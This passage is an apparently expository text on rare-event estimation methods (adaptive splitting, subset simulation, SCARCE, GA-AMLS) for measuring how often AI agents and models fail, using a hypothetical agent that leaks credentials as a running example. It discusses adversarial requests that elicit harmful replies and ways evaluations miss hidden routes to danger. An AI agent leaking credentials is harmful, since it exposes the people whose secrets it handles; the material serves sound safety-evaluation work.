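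The estimate is $(1-1/N)^J$. For a Poisson variable, $\mathbb{E}[s^J] = e^{\lambda(s-1)}$. Setting $s = 1-1/N$ gives the average of the estimate, and setting $s=(1-1/N)^2$ gives its average square:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = e^{\ln p} = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat p^2] = e^{2\ln p - (\ln p)/N} = p^2\,p^{-1/N}$$

The squared relative error is therefore

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat p]}{p^2} = p^{-1/N} - 1 \approx \frac{-\ln p}{N}$$

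For $p$ = 1 in 100,000 and $N$ = 1,000, the relative error is about 11%. The algorithm takes about 11,500 rounds, each continuing one run, which brings the total to about 12,500 with the 1,000 initial runs. Bréhier confirms that for large $N$ this error matches the limit for ideally placed fixed thresholds, so in the idealized setting the evaluator loses no accuracy by not knowing where to put them.

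Five fixed stages of 1,000 runs each had an error of 21%. The adaptive method reaches the same error with $N$ = 257 and about 3,200 runs in total, which is about a third fewer. It needs fewer runs because it keeps the survivors. The last-particle algorithm adds only one continued run per threshold, whereas fixed effort starts $N$ new runs at every threshold, so thousands of thresholds would take far too many runs. Comparing the methods by number of runs slightly favours the adaptive method, because it follows every continued run to the end of the task, while a fixed-effort run stops once it crosses the next threshold. The effect is small because, at a pass rate of 0.1, nine out of ten fixed-effort runs never cross and also go to the end. The comparison also favours the fixed design in one way, because its 5,000 runs don't include its pilot experiment.

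Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset calculate that estimating a probability $p$ with a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\left((\ln p)^2 - \ln p\right)/\varepsilon^2$ runs if $N$ is large. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, a 10% error takes about 14,400 runs, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. If $p$ is 1 in 10 million, it takes about 27,600 runs, compared with a billion.

These figures are the best case. For $k=1$ and large $N$, Gozzo shows that the variance with any score is at least the idealized value, $-p^2\ln p/N$, and at most $2p(1-p)/N$, which is twice the variance of direct sampling with $N$ runs. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, the upper bound is about 17,000 times the lower one. With a bad enough score, adaptive splitting could therefore be less accurate than the $N$ runs it started from, and take more computation.

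### Why the estimate stays unbiased

The estimate is unbiased even though the thresholds are chosen from the same runs that produce it, a practice that can introduce bias in other settings. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues proved in the *Annals of Applied Probability* in 2016 that $\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p$ for every number of runs $N$, every $k$ from 1 to $N-1$, and every progress score with a target value that all dangerous runs exceed. Earlier proofs had covered only the idealized setting.

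To see why this works, suppose the evaluator has all $N$ logs but reads them gradually. She slowly raises a threshold from the bottom of the scale and reads each log only up to the first step where the score exceeds the current threshold. If a run's score never gets that high, she reads its log to the end. She stops when she has read $k$ logs to the end, at which point the threshold is at $Z$.

At that moment she has read each surviving log only as far as its entry state. The unread part did not influence the choice of $Z$, so it is still as random as a fresh continuation from the same state. The survivors and the new copies can therefore be treated alike, as if $Z$ had been fixed in advance.

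The rest of the argument follows the one for fixed thresholds, which tracked $M$, the sum of each run's weight times its committor. The removed runs contribute nothing to $M$, because they ended without exceeding the target score and so cannot contain the dangerous event. The weight of each survivor falls by a factor of $(N-K)/N$. Counting the survivor itself, the number of runs that continue from its entry state is on average

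$$1 + \frac{K}{N-K} = \frac{N}{N-K}$$

The two factors cancel, so the expected value of $M$ is the same after the round as before it. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues make this rigorous with Doob's optional stopping theorem. In gambling terms, the theorem says that a player in a fair game cannot change her expected winnings by choosing when to stop, as long as she decides only on the basis of what has already happened. (It also needs some limit on the stakes or the length of play, which the algorithm satisfies because the total weight of all runs, including the removed ones, always stays at 1.)

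The proof requires each snapshot to contain the full state of the agent and its environment, and the copies to continue with the agent's ordinary randomness. The threshold may depend only on what the runs did up to that threshold, so an evaluator may not move it after reading how the survivors ended. The algorithm must also finish after a finite number of rounds. As with fixed thresholds, the score does not have to be a good measure of danger.

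The theorem also covers several variations. An evaluator may set the threshold from a random subset of the runs to avoid sorting them all. She may make extra copies of runs that take a neglected route to the dangerous event, as long as she divides their weights by the expected number of copies. For example, she might copy runs that leak the credentials through a public code repository instead of by email. The final weighted runs also give unbiased estimates of quantities other than $p$, such as the average number of credentials leaked per run.

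Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues checked the theorem on a simulated particle that tends to drift away from its target. They tried six combinations of $N$ (10 to 200) and $k$ (1 to 20) and repeated the experiment six million times for each. All six average estimates were between 3.59 and 3.61 in 10,000, which agreed with 600 million runs of direct sampling. In a harder version, all six were about 1.2 in 10 billion.

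However, the individual estimates in the harder version were much more scattered than the idealized formula predicts. For $N=100$ and $k=1$, the formula gives a relative error of about 50%, but the width of the published confidence interval implies several hundred per cent. This is probably because the particle moved in large steps. A particle that lands far above a threshold is much more likely to reach the target than one that barely crosses it, so the entry states were not equally dangerous. Agents may well have the same problem, since an agent that has only listed a directory can copy all the credentials with a single command.

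### Parallel runs and confidence intervals

The last-particle algorithm needs the fewest runs for a given accuracy in the idealized setting, but it is slow because its rounds must run one after another. At ten minutes a run, 11,500 rounds take 80 days, and extra machines do not help once the initial runs are finished. Replacing more runs per round shortens the total time. The table approximates the effect for $p$ = 1 in 100,000 and $N$ = 1,000, using the variance formula for fixed thresholds.

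| Runs replaced per round ($k$) | Rounds | Continued runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,500 | 11,500 | 10.8% |
| 10 | 1,145 | 11,450 | 10.8% |
| 100 | 109 | 10,900 | 11.1% |
| 500 | 16 | 8,000 | 12.9% |

With $k=100$ and 100 machines, the experiment takes about 20 hours including the initial runs, and the error hardly changes. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because every round lasts as long as its slowest run.

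Another way to use many machines is to run separate small experiments and average the results. Bréhier and Lelièvre recommend choosing an $N$ that one processor can handle and repeating the experiment on as many processors as are available. This works because the estimator is unbiased at every $N$. If small experiments were biased, averaging more of them would not remove the bias.

Very small experiments lose some accuracy. One hundred repetitions with $N=10$ take about 12,500 runs, the same as one experiment with $N=1{,}000$, but their average has an error of 14.7% instead of 10.8%. Ten repetitions with $N=100$ reduce the error to 11.0%, but take almost nine days on ten machines.

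As with fixed effort, the spread between repetitions also shows how large the error is. If $M$ repetitions have a mean of $\bar p$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar p \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With only ten repetitions, the multiplier should be 2.26, which in the idealized setting with $N=100$ gives an interval of roughly ±25% around the estimate. The average must be the ordinary mean of all repetitions, including any that ended in zero, because the theorem does not apply to the median or the average of the logarithms. The interval can be much too narrow if the expected value depends mostly on a few very large estimates that have not yet appeared in the sample, a problem known as apparent bias.

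Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest repeating the experiment with a different score and checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, since by the theorem the expected estimate is the same for every admissible score. In the credentials example, one set of repetitions could use the judge's rating and another a program that tracks which files the agent has opened and where it has copied their contents. If the intervals are far apart, either the implementation has a mistake or at least one of the scores needs many more repetitions. Overlapping intervals are weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both sets of repetitions may miss the same route to the leak.

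## Subset simulation and the statistical verification of neural networks

Splitting as described so far relies on randomness during the run. The evaluator copies a half-finished run, and the copies diverge because the agent samples its next tokens. Many systems, however, are deterministic once they receive an input. An image classifier gives the same output for the same image, and a language model with greedy decoding gives the same reply to the same prompt. The only randomness is in the choice of input, so copying a promising input would just reproduce the same result.

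Engineers often face this version of the problem, because the loads on a structure are uncertain but its response to a given load follows from mechanics. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck proposed *subset simulation* for engineering reliability problems in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). Like splitting, it expresses a small failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. It generates new samples by slightly changing the inputs that came closest to failure.

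An evaluator can sometimes treat chance that arises during a run as chance in the input. A building shakes over time, but *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) notes that a simulation generates the whole history of loads from independent random variables. An agent's run would likewise be a fixed function of its input if that input included a list of every random number the run would use. But changing one early number might change a token and everything the agent does afterwards. Copying a saved state avoids this because it preserves the run up to that point. For agents, subset simulation therefore seems better suited to the part of the risk that comes from the prompt or the task.

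### How subset simulation works

Suppose the input $x$ consists of $D$ random numbers, and the evaluator gives the system's response a score $\phi(x)$. The system fails if the score reaches a fixed value $\ell^*$. The inputs above a lower threshold form a larger region that contains all the failures, so a rising series of thresholds defines nested regions that shrink towards the failure region. With 1,000 samples per stage, the procedure goes like this:

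1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random, run the system on each, and compute the scores.
2. Set a threshold that the 100 highest-scoring inputs pass. Keep these as seeds and discard the other 900.
3. Start a random walk from each seed. Each walk takes nine steps and never leaves the region above the threshold. The 100 seeds and the 900 new inputs make up the next set of 1,000.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 inputs in the current set are failures.
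5. If this took $m-1$ thresholds and the last set contains $n_F$ failures, the estimate is $\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1} \times n_F/1{,}000$.

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) gives 0.1 as a common pass rate for each threshold. At that rate, estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes four thresholds and about 4,600 evaluations of the system.

The difficult part is step 3, because the new inputs must follow the original input distribution, restricted to the region above the threshold. Subset simulation uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a random walk that accepts some small changes and rejects others. In its original form, the Metropolis algorithm, the walk proposes a random change from $x$ to $x'$ and accepts it with probability

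$$\min\left(1, \frac{f(x')}{f(x)}\right)$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the inputs. If the walk rejects the change, it stays at $x$ and counts $x$ again.

Suppose input A is twice as probable as input B, and the walk is equally likely to propose either one from the other. It accepts every proposed move from B to A, but only half of those from A to B. The moves in the two directions balance once the walk spends twice as much time at A as at B, so it visits inputs in proportion to their probability. The evaluator also rejects any candidate whose score is below the threshold. The walk needs no warm-up period, because the seeds are samples that already passed the threshold and so have roughly the right distribution.

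OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* explains that the original algorithm becomes inefficient when the input has many components. If the input is 1,000 independent standard normal numbers and each proposal changes every number by about 0.5, the proposed input is almost always much less probable than the current one, and the chance of accepting it is below one in a trillion. The steps would have to be about ten times smaller for the walk to accept a reasonable share of proposals, and then it would hardly move.

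*Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) describes Au and Beck's solution, which was to decide on each component separately. The walk proposes a change to the first number and accepts or rejects it using that number's own density, then does the same for each of the others. In the example, it accepts about 84% of the individual changes. The evaluator then runs the system once on the resulting candidate and keeps it if its score is above the threshold. The components must be independent, but an evaluator can usually arrange that by building the input from independent random numbers.

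Samples from the same walk are correlated, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, independent samples would give a relative error of 21%, as in the five-stage design with fixed thresholds. If each sample after the first stage carries only a quarter as much information as an independent one, the error rises to 39%.

The estimate also has a small bias, which Wang and colleagues give as order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples per stage. The proof that adaptive splitting is unbiased requires each copy's path to be simulated anew from the moment it crosses the threshold. In subset simulation, however, a new sample starts from a complete input whose score is already known, and the new sample's score tends to be similar.

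### Failure probabilities of image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They asked how probable a failure was, while other researchers who wanted guarantees about a network mostly asked whether any input in a given region could cause one. They argued that a self-driving car's object classifier is unlikely to be perfect, so the car's manufacturer needs to know how often the classifier fails.

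Their method needs a network, a distribution of inputs and a score. In the main example, the network has classified an image correctly as class $c$, and the inputs are copies of this image with random noise. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to $\varepsilon$, and all such changes are equally likely. The score is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x) - z_c(x)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the network's raw output for class $i$. The score is negative while the network still prefers the correct class, and it reaches zero when another class catches up. A noisy image with a score of −0.5 is thus closer to a misclassification than one with −8, although the network labels both correctly.

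Webb and colleagues call their algorithm adaptive multilevel splitting, but it closely resembles subset simulation. After each threshold, they draw all $N$ starting points from the survivors, with replacement, and apply $M$ Metropolis steps to each. Only the final positions count as samples. They adjust the step size to keep the acceptance rate near 23%, a standard target for random walks in many dimensions.

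Webb and colleagues also had to handle the case where the true probability is exactly zero. If no noisy image can fool the network, the thresholds approach zero without reaching it, and the algorithm never stops. They therefore set a floor $P_{\min}$ and report zero as soon as the running product falls below it.

The first test of the method used CollisionDetection, a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The dataset comes with 500 properties that the network should satisfy. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of them fail for some inputs and the other 328 always hold. With 10,000 samples, 1,000 steps per threshold and a pass rate of 0.1, splitting classified all 500 correctly. Direct sampling with 10 billion inputs found no violations of the 8 properties that fail most rarely.

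They then tried larger networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes). The splitting estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

| Dataset | Network | Direct samples per estimate | Time, direct sampling | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | six inputs, about 60 hidden units | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
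| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion | 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | about 2 million parameters | 5 million | 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

Inputs with more components needed longer walks. On MNIST, 250 steps per threshold gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values, and Webb and colleagues used up to 2,000 steps for them. Pass rates of 0.25 and 0.5 biased the estimates unless the walks were long, although in the idealized theory a higher pass rate always reduces the variance. Using 1,000 or 100,000 samples instead of 10,000 made no visible difference.

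These settings are practical only because the networks are small. Ten thousand samples with 1,000 steps each require 10 million evaluations per threshold, so subset simulation on agents would have to use far fewer steps.

The smallest probability in these experiments is the floor, which Webb and colleagues set at $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, for a study of networks during training. Splitting reaches this floor in about 109 thresholds with a pass rate of 0.1. Nobody can check a probability this small by direct sampling. On CollisionDetection, the accuracy comparison covers only properties that fail for more than about 3 in 10 million inputs.

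### Estimates and proofs

A positive estimate from splitting also proves that the network can fail, because the final set of samples contains at least one input that makes it fail. An estimate of zero does not prove that the network cannot fail, because the algorithm returns zero when the running product falls below the floor before it finds a failure. The failures may be extremely improbable, or they may lie in an isolated region that the random walks never entered, in which case the true probability could be well above the floor. The OpenTURNS documentation mentions known counterexamples in which subset simulation does not converge to the true probability.

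Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but it can require a lot of computation. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Some researchers therefore compute *certificates* for single images. A certificate uses a simplified outer limit on what the network could output under any permitted noise. If even the worst output within this limit is harmless, the image is safe. Otherwise, the image may or may not be safe.

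Webb and colleagues compared splitting with the certificate method on 50 MNIST images while a network was being trained for robustness. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on the share for which no permitted noise can make the network err. The share for which splitting reports a probability below the floor is an upper bound, because splitting can miss real failures but any failure it finds is real. The certificate method ran out of memory for noise of 0.2 and 0.3, and for noise of 0.1 during the first 31 rounds of training. Splitting worked throughout, and showed that after about 20 rounds the network was becoming less robust to noise of 0.3 while becoming more robust to noise of 0.2.

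The right choice between the two depends on how failures arise. Webb and colleagues say their method, which estimates a probability, may be the wrong one against a capable adversary, who needs only one bad input and does not care how rare it is. A probability is more useful when inputs occur by chance.

This probability also applies only to noise around one particular image. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to a whole distribution of images. A program generates random but realistic inputs, and for each one they check whether the local failure probability is below a tolerated level $t$. The share of inputs that pass, plotted against $t$, describes the network as a whole.

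By a standard bound, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,000 inputs. Running splitting on all of them, at three minutes each, would take more than a month. Li and colleagues therefore use a shortcut based on the score that Webb and colleagues use. When the noise is small, this score is roughly a sum of many small contributions from single pixels, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. A few samples are enough to estimate its mean and standard deviation, and the failure probability is the area under the normal curve above zero. If the mean is five standard deviations below zero, this is about 3 in 10 million. Small departures from the normal curve can greatly change the estimate that far from the mean, so Li and colleagues use splitting to calibrate the shortcut.

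### Random prompts

Text does not allow the small changes that these random walks need. Brightening a pixel slightly leaves an image almost the same, but words have no intermediate values, and replacing one can change a model's whole reply. Three research teams published methods for avoiding this problem in 2026.

RARETRAP, a system by Eshra and colleagues, builds prompts from continuous random numbers. It starts with a vector $z$ of 200 independent standard normal numbers, which a fixed transformation turns into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model. It replaces each point with the token whose embedding is nearest, joins the 40 tokens into a prompt, and sends the prompt to the model under test. Subset simulation then samples new values of $z$ with component-wise Metropolis steps, and many small changes to $z$ alter only some of the tokens.

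They looked for two behaviours that waste computing time: replies of 20,000 tokens or more, and replies that repeat themselves almost completely. The score is the reply's length or a measure of its repetition. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and then 20,000. After 3,700 evaluations, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 3.35 in 10,000. If the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match it. The real advantage is smaller because the samples resemble one another.

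Eshra and colleagues first send 200 random prompts. If at least 20 trigger the behaviour, they report that fraction and stop without using splitting. The results in the abstract from as few as 200 evaluations are of this kind. Of the 40 tests on open models, 16 ended at this stage, and the other 24 needed between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. The table shows some of the results.

| Model tested | Source of the embeddings | Behaviour | Estimated probability | Evaluations |
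|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | long reply | 1.0 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | the model itself | long reply | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | long reply | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-0.6B | long reply | 0.0131 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | the model itself | repetition | 0.00041 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-0.6B | long reply | 0.000335 | 3,700 |

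These probabilities are for prompts made by the transformation, most of which probably look nothing like what people write. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Using another model's embeddings changes the prompts and therefore the probability, which fell by a factor of almost 60 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the prompts as a common reference for comparing models, not as a guide to rates in deployment. Such comparisons are reasonable as long as all models receive prompts from the same source.

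The estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude use the providers' default sampling instead of greedy decoding, so they account for randomness in both the prompt and the reply.

In four cases, Eshra and colleagues averaged five runs of the procedure and compared the result with direct sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons. They also warn that ties can bias the results, since different values of $z$ can give the same prompt and different prompts can give replies of the same length. None of their estimates is below 1 in 10,000, so the tests provide little evidence about rarer events, where splitting should have its greatest advantage.

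### Splitting inside the network

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested much smaller probabilities, from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Their method, GA-AMLS, works with a language model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally, instead of text. It uses the last activation before the model computes scores for the next token. In the models they studied, this activation consists of 512 numbers, which a random walk can change by small amounts.

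The rare event is that the model ranks one particular token highest. The progress score is this token's output minus the highest output among the other tokens, as in Webb and colleagues' work on images. To estimate which activations are probable, Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to the activations the model produces on sample inputs. They chose a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. In their tuning tests, normal distributions led to errors about five times larger.

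The walk uses a refined Metropolis step,

$$x' = x + h\,\nabla \log \pi(x) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi$$

where $\pi$ is the fitted distribution, $h$ the step size and $\xi$ random noise. The middle term, a gradient, pulls the walk towards typical activations. Only the thresholds push it towards the rare token. This worked better than an ordinary random walk, even one with twice as many steps.

Parulekar and Liu used a benchmark by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, which has three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random tokens. Each reference probability came from about 4.3 billion direct samples. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling over input texts often found no cases, so its estimate was zero. QLD, a competing method that also works on activations, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different activations as if they were independent. It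 avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS had the best results for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better. An evaluator who worries about missing a danger might therefore prefer QLD, even though it was less accurate on average. The reference probabilities are uncertain at the low end, since a probability of 1 in a billion corresponds to only about four events in the direct sample, which gives a relative error of 48%.

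GA-AMLS estimates a probability under a fitted distribution of activations, so any mismatch between the fit and real activations introduces error into the estimate. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to such a mismatch. The walk may also reach activations that no text can produce, so the estimate may include events that would never occur in use. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a diagnostic tool, not a certificate of safety. Their models are tiny by current standards, and the event is a single token, whereas a dangerous act by an agent usually takes many tokens over several steps.

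### Scores learned from examples

In all the work above, researchers could write down a sensible score, such as a margin between outputs or the length of a reply. But there is no obvious formula for whether a reply is harmful. Wang and colleagues address this in SCARCE by learning the score from labelled examples. A neural network turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. A "ruler" then measures how near a new case is to the known failures, for instance by its distance from their centre, and subset simulation uses this measurement as the score.

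Direct sampling on MNIST gave an average misclassification probability of about 4.03 in 1,000. Five versions of SCARCE gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while a traditional subset simulation gave 9.6. Wang and colleagues report that SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the traditional method's, with roughly 50% more evaluations. They attribute the traditional method's poor result to badly chosen thresholds, and Webb and colleagues closely matched direct sampling on the same dataset using a hand-made score, so the comparison does not show that hand-made scores are inaccurate. Misclassification was also not very rare in this test, at about 4 in 1,000.

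The language-model experiments concerned harmful replies to adversarial requests. One model wrote the requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them, and a judge model rated the answers. The embeddings came from inside the judge, and the best measure was the position along the direction in which they varied most.

No ruler separates harmful from harmless replies perfectly, so SCARCE first estimates the probability of a substitute event $A$, that the ruler's reading exceeds a chosen value. It then corrects for the difference between $A$ and the true event $T$, a harmful reply:

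$$P(T) = P(A) \times \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(A \mid T)}$$

The corrected probability is the probability of $A$ multiplied by the share of replies with high readings that are harmful, then divided by the share of harmful replies that get high readings. Both shares come from labelled data. If $A$ has a probability of 2 in 10,000, 60% of replies with high readings are harmful, and 75% of harmful replies get high readings, the corrected probability is 1.6 in 10,000.

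Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6% against their reference probabilities, but those references were uncertain by about 28%. The result therefore shows agreement within that uncertainty, not an accuracy of 2.6%. A ruler that had been among the five best on MNIST was off by 57%. When they switched to another style of attack, the old correction produced an error of about 42%. They had to recalculate it from new labelled examples to reduce the error to 2.9%.

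The probability refers to a hypothetical population of users in which a fraction $\eta$ are adversaries. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which direct sampling can measure easily. Wang and colleagues multiply this rate by $\eta$, so if one user in a thousand is an adversary, the probability is between 5 and 25 in 100,000. The event is rare because they assume that few users are adversaries, and they acknowledge that the population does not model how real users behave. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether SCARCE can find failures that are rare without such an assumption.

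SCARCE also comes with a bound that holds wherever the procedure stops, provided the estimated pass rates are not too high on average. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would imply a true rate of at least 1 in 200,000. The bound does not limit how far the true rate may exceed the estimate, which is what somebody deciding whether to release a model would most want to know.

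A learned score also needs examples of failure before the search begins. Wang and colleagues had thousands of harmful requests with rated replies. An evaluator estimating how often an agent would leak credentials may have no recorded leaks, and would then have to stage some or build the score from the steps that lead up to a leak.

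## What makes a progress score good or poor

SCARCE's ruler measures how closely a case resembles known failures, whereas splitting works best with the committor, the probability that an unfinished run will end in the dangerous event. The two often rise together, but a run can resemble past leaks and be harmless, or look routine when it is one command away from a leak. When splitting copies trajectories, a poor score doesn't bias the estimator, but it can skew the estimates so much that nearly all of them fall far below the true probability.

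### The committor as the ideal score

The committor $u(x)$ from the proof of unbiasedness would be the best score if the evaluator knew it. Liu and colleagues, who work with partly written texts, call it the prefix value function.

Suppose she places thresholds at committor values of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1. A run that has just reached the threshold at 1 in 1,000 has, by definition, one chance in 1,000 of ending in a leak. To leak, it must first reach the threshold at 1 in 100, and its chance from there is 1 in 100. If $q$ is the chance of getting from one threshold to the next, then

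$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} = q \times \frac{1}{100}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{10}$$

The calculation depends only on the run's committor. Two runs with the same committor have the same $q$, even if one opened the credentials file at step 8 and the other at step 150. So it doesn't matter which snapshots the evaluator copies, and the error formulas for the ideal case hold.

This assumes that runs land exactly on each threshold, but an agent's run may skip past one if a single command takes it much closer to a leak. Bréhier and Lelièvre cite a proof that no other score gives adaptive splitting a lower variance, but that proof also assumes processes that move continuously in time, and large numbers of runs.

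The committor at the start of the task is $p$, the number the experiment is supposed to find, so anyone who could calculate the committor would have no reason to run the experiment. Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, describe an estimator that uses the committor both to select runs and to steer them. With the exact committor and a fixed starting state, it would return exactly $p$ every time, even with a single run.

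Splitting uses only the order of the scores. If the evaluator replaces the committor with its logarithm, or any other increasing function of it, and adjusts the thresholds to match, she copies exactly the same runs. This helps because she may be able to tell which of two runs is closer to a leak without knowing either run's probability of leaking.

### The steps that remain

The committor depends on time as well as on what the agent has done. Bréhier and Lelièvre give the formula for a particle that moves at random without drift, where the event is that the particle is above 1 at the final time $T$:

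$$u(t,x) = 1 - F\left(\frac{1-x}{\sqrt{T-t}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the particle's position at time $t$, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose $T$ is 1 and the particle is at 0.5. At the start, its chance of finishing above 1 is 31%. With a hundredth of the time left, its chance from the same position is about 3 in 10 million.

The particle's position alone is a poor score, partly because it rewards runs that rise above 1 early and then fall back. Bréhier and Lelièvre propose a score that, below the target level, measures how far the particle still has to go. Above the level, the score is the fraction of the total time that has passed, so a run keeps raising its score only by being above the level at later times.

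They compared the two scores on a particle with a strong downward drift, for which the true probability was 7.7 in 10 trillion. With position as the score, only 1% of 40,000 repetitions gave a nonzero estimate, although the average of all 40,000 was within 2% of the true value. With the time-dependent score, every repetition gave a positive estimate, but the variance was only about 40% lower and still about 3,000 times the ideal value. Estimates may therefore be very inaccurate even when a score reliably makes them positive.

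The same problem arises when an agent must leak the credentials before step 200 for the event to count. If the score is the furthest stage reached, a run that opens the file at step 8 gets the same score as one that opens it at step 195, when there may be too few steps left to copy and send the contents. Bréhier and Lelièvre also describe a version in which the level a run must exceed rises over time. For an agent, a run would need more progress at step 150 than at step 50 to get the same score.

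### Severity, resemblance and probability

The probability of danger is different from the harm the agent has already done and from how much the run looks like a dangerous one, though the three are easy to confuse. The table compares them for four imaginary runs, using rough guesses for the values.

| State of the run | Severity so far | Resemblance to past leaks | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
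| The agent has copied the credentials to a temporary file, but has one step left and needs three to send them | high | high | zero |
| The agent is writing a training guide about credential leaks | none | high | very low |
| The agent is about to upload a folder of logs that happens to contain the credentials | none | low | high |
| The agent found an administrator's password early on and keeps getting "permission denied" | low | low | moderate |

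A severity score works if harm builds up gradually and each bit of harm makes more harm likely, but it does badly if the dangerous act happens all at once. A resemblance score depends on the examples it is based on, so it can be quite accurate for leaks similar to those examples and useless for a new kind of leak.

The two possible mistakes have different consequences. Overrating the training guide wastes copies on a run that will probably never leak anything. The evaluator can partly make up for this with a bigger budget. Underrating the log upload may remove the run before it leaks, and then the evaluator can't tell from the results that this route exists.

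### The cost of unequal entry states

A two-stage experiment shows how the differences between entry states affect the error. Suppose $N$ runs start from the beginning, a fraction $p_1$ of runs reaches the threshold on average, and each run that does so continues as $c$ copies. Let $\bar u$ be the average committor of the entry states, and let $v$ be the variance of their committors divided by $\bar u^2$. If all entry states are equally dangerous, $v$ is zero. The squared relative error is

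$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat p]}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1}{p_1}\left(\frac{1}{c\,\bar u} + \left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)(1+v)\right) - 1\right]$$

With $c = 1$, this is the formula for direct sampling. Making more copies shrinks the $\bar u$ term but cannot remove the $v$ term.

For example, if $N$ is 1,000, $p_1$ is 0.1 and $\bar u$ is 1 in 10,000, then $p$ is again 1 in 100,000. If all entry states are equally dangerous, the relative error falls towards 9.5% as the number of copies grows. If nine in ten entry states are harmless and the rest are equally dangerous, $v$ is 9 and the limit is 31%. If only one entry state in 1,000 is dangerous, with a committor of 0.1, $v$ is 999 and the relative error stays above 300% however many copies the evaluator makes. Only about 100 runs reach the threshold, so about nine experiments in ten include no dangerous entry state and give an estimate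 of zero.

In 1998, Glasserman and colleagues modelled two-stage splitting by giving each run that crosses the threshold a random success probability, which all its copies share. They proved that splitting loses efficiency when runs seldom cross the threshold through a certain state, but the runs that go on to the rare event often cross there. Nearly all the copies then start from other states, which are less likely to lead to the rare event.

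### Two routes and apparent bias

In a more extreme case, most of the risk comes from runs whose score stays low until the last step. Suppose the true probability of a leak is 1 in 100,000. One tenth of it comes from a visible route, on which the agent finds the credentials file, opens it, copies it and so on, and the score rises at each stage. The other nine tenths come from a hidden route, on which the agent uploads a folder of logs without noticing that the file is inside. The score on the hidden route is zero until the upload, when the run crosses all the thresholds at once. Suppose also that runs cannot switch from the visible route to the hidden one, because an agent that has opened the file knows to leave it out of any upload.

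The evaluator uses fixed effort with $N$ = 1,000 and thresholds that divide the visible route into six stages, each with a pass rate of 0.1. Copies made at the thresholds can only continue along the visible route. The hidden route can therefore appear only among the 1,000 runs that start from the beginning, and the chance that at least one of them takes it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000009)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

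In the other 99.1% of experiments, the estimate is close to 1 in a million, the probability of the visible route alone. When a starting run does take the hidden route, it has a weight of 1/1,000 and has already leaked the credentials, so the estimate is about 1 in 1,000. The average is

$$0.991 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.009 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

which is correct. But nearly every individual estimate is ten times too low, and the rest are a hundred times too high. This is *apparent bias*. An unbiased estimator looks biased because the rare large values that correct its average seldom turn up.

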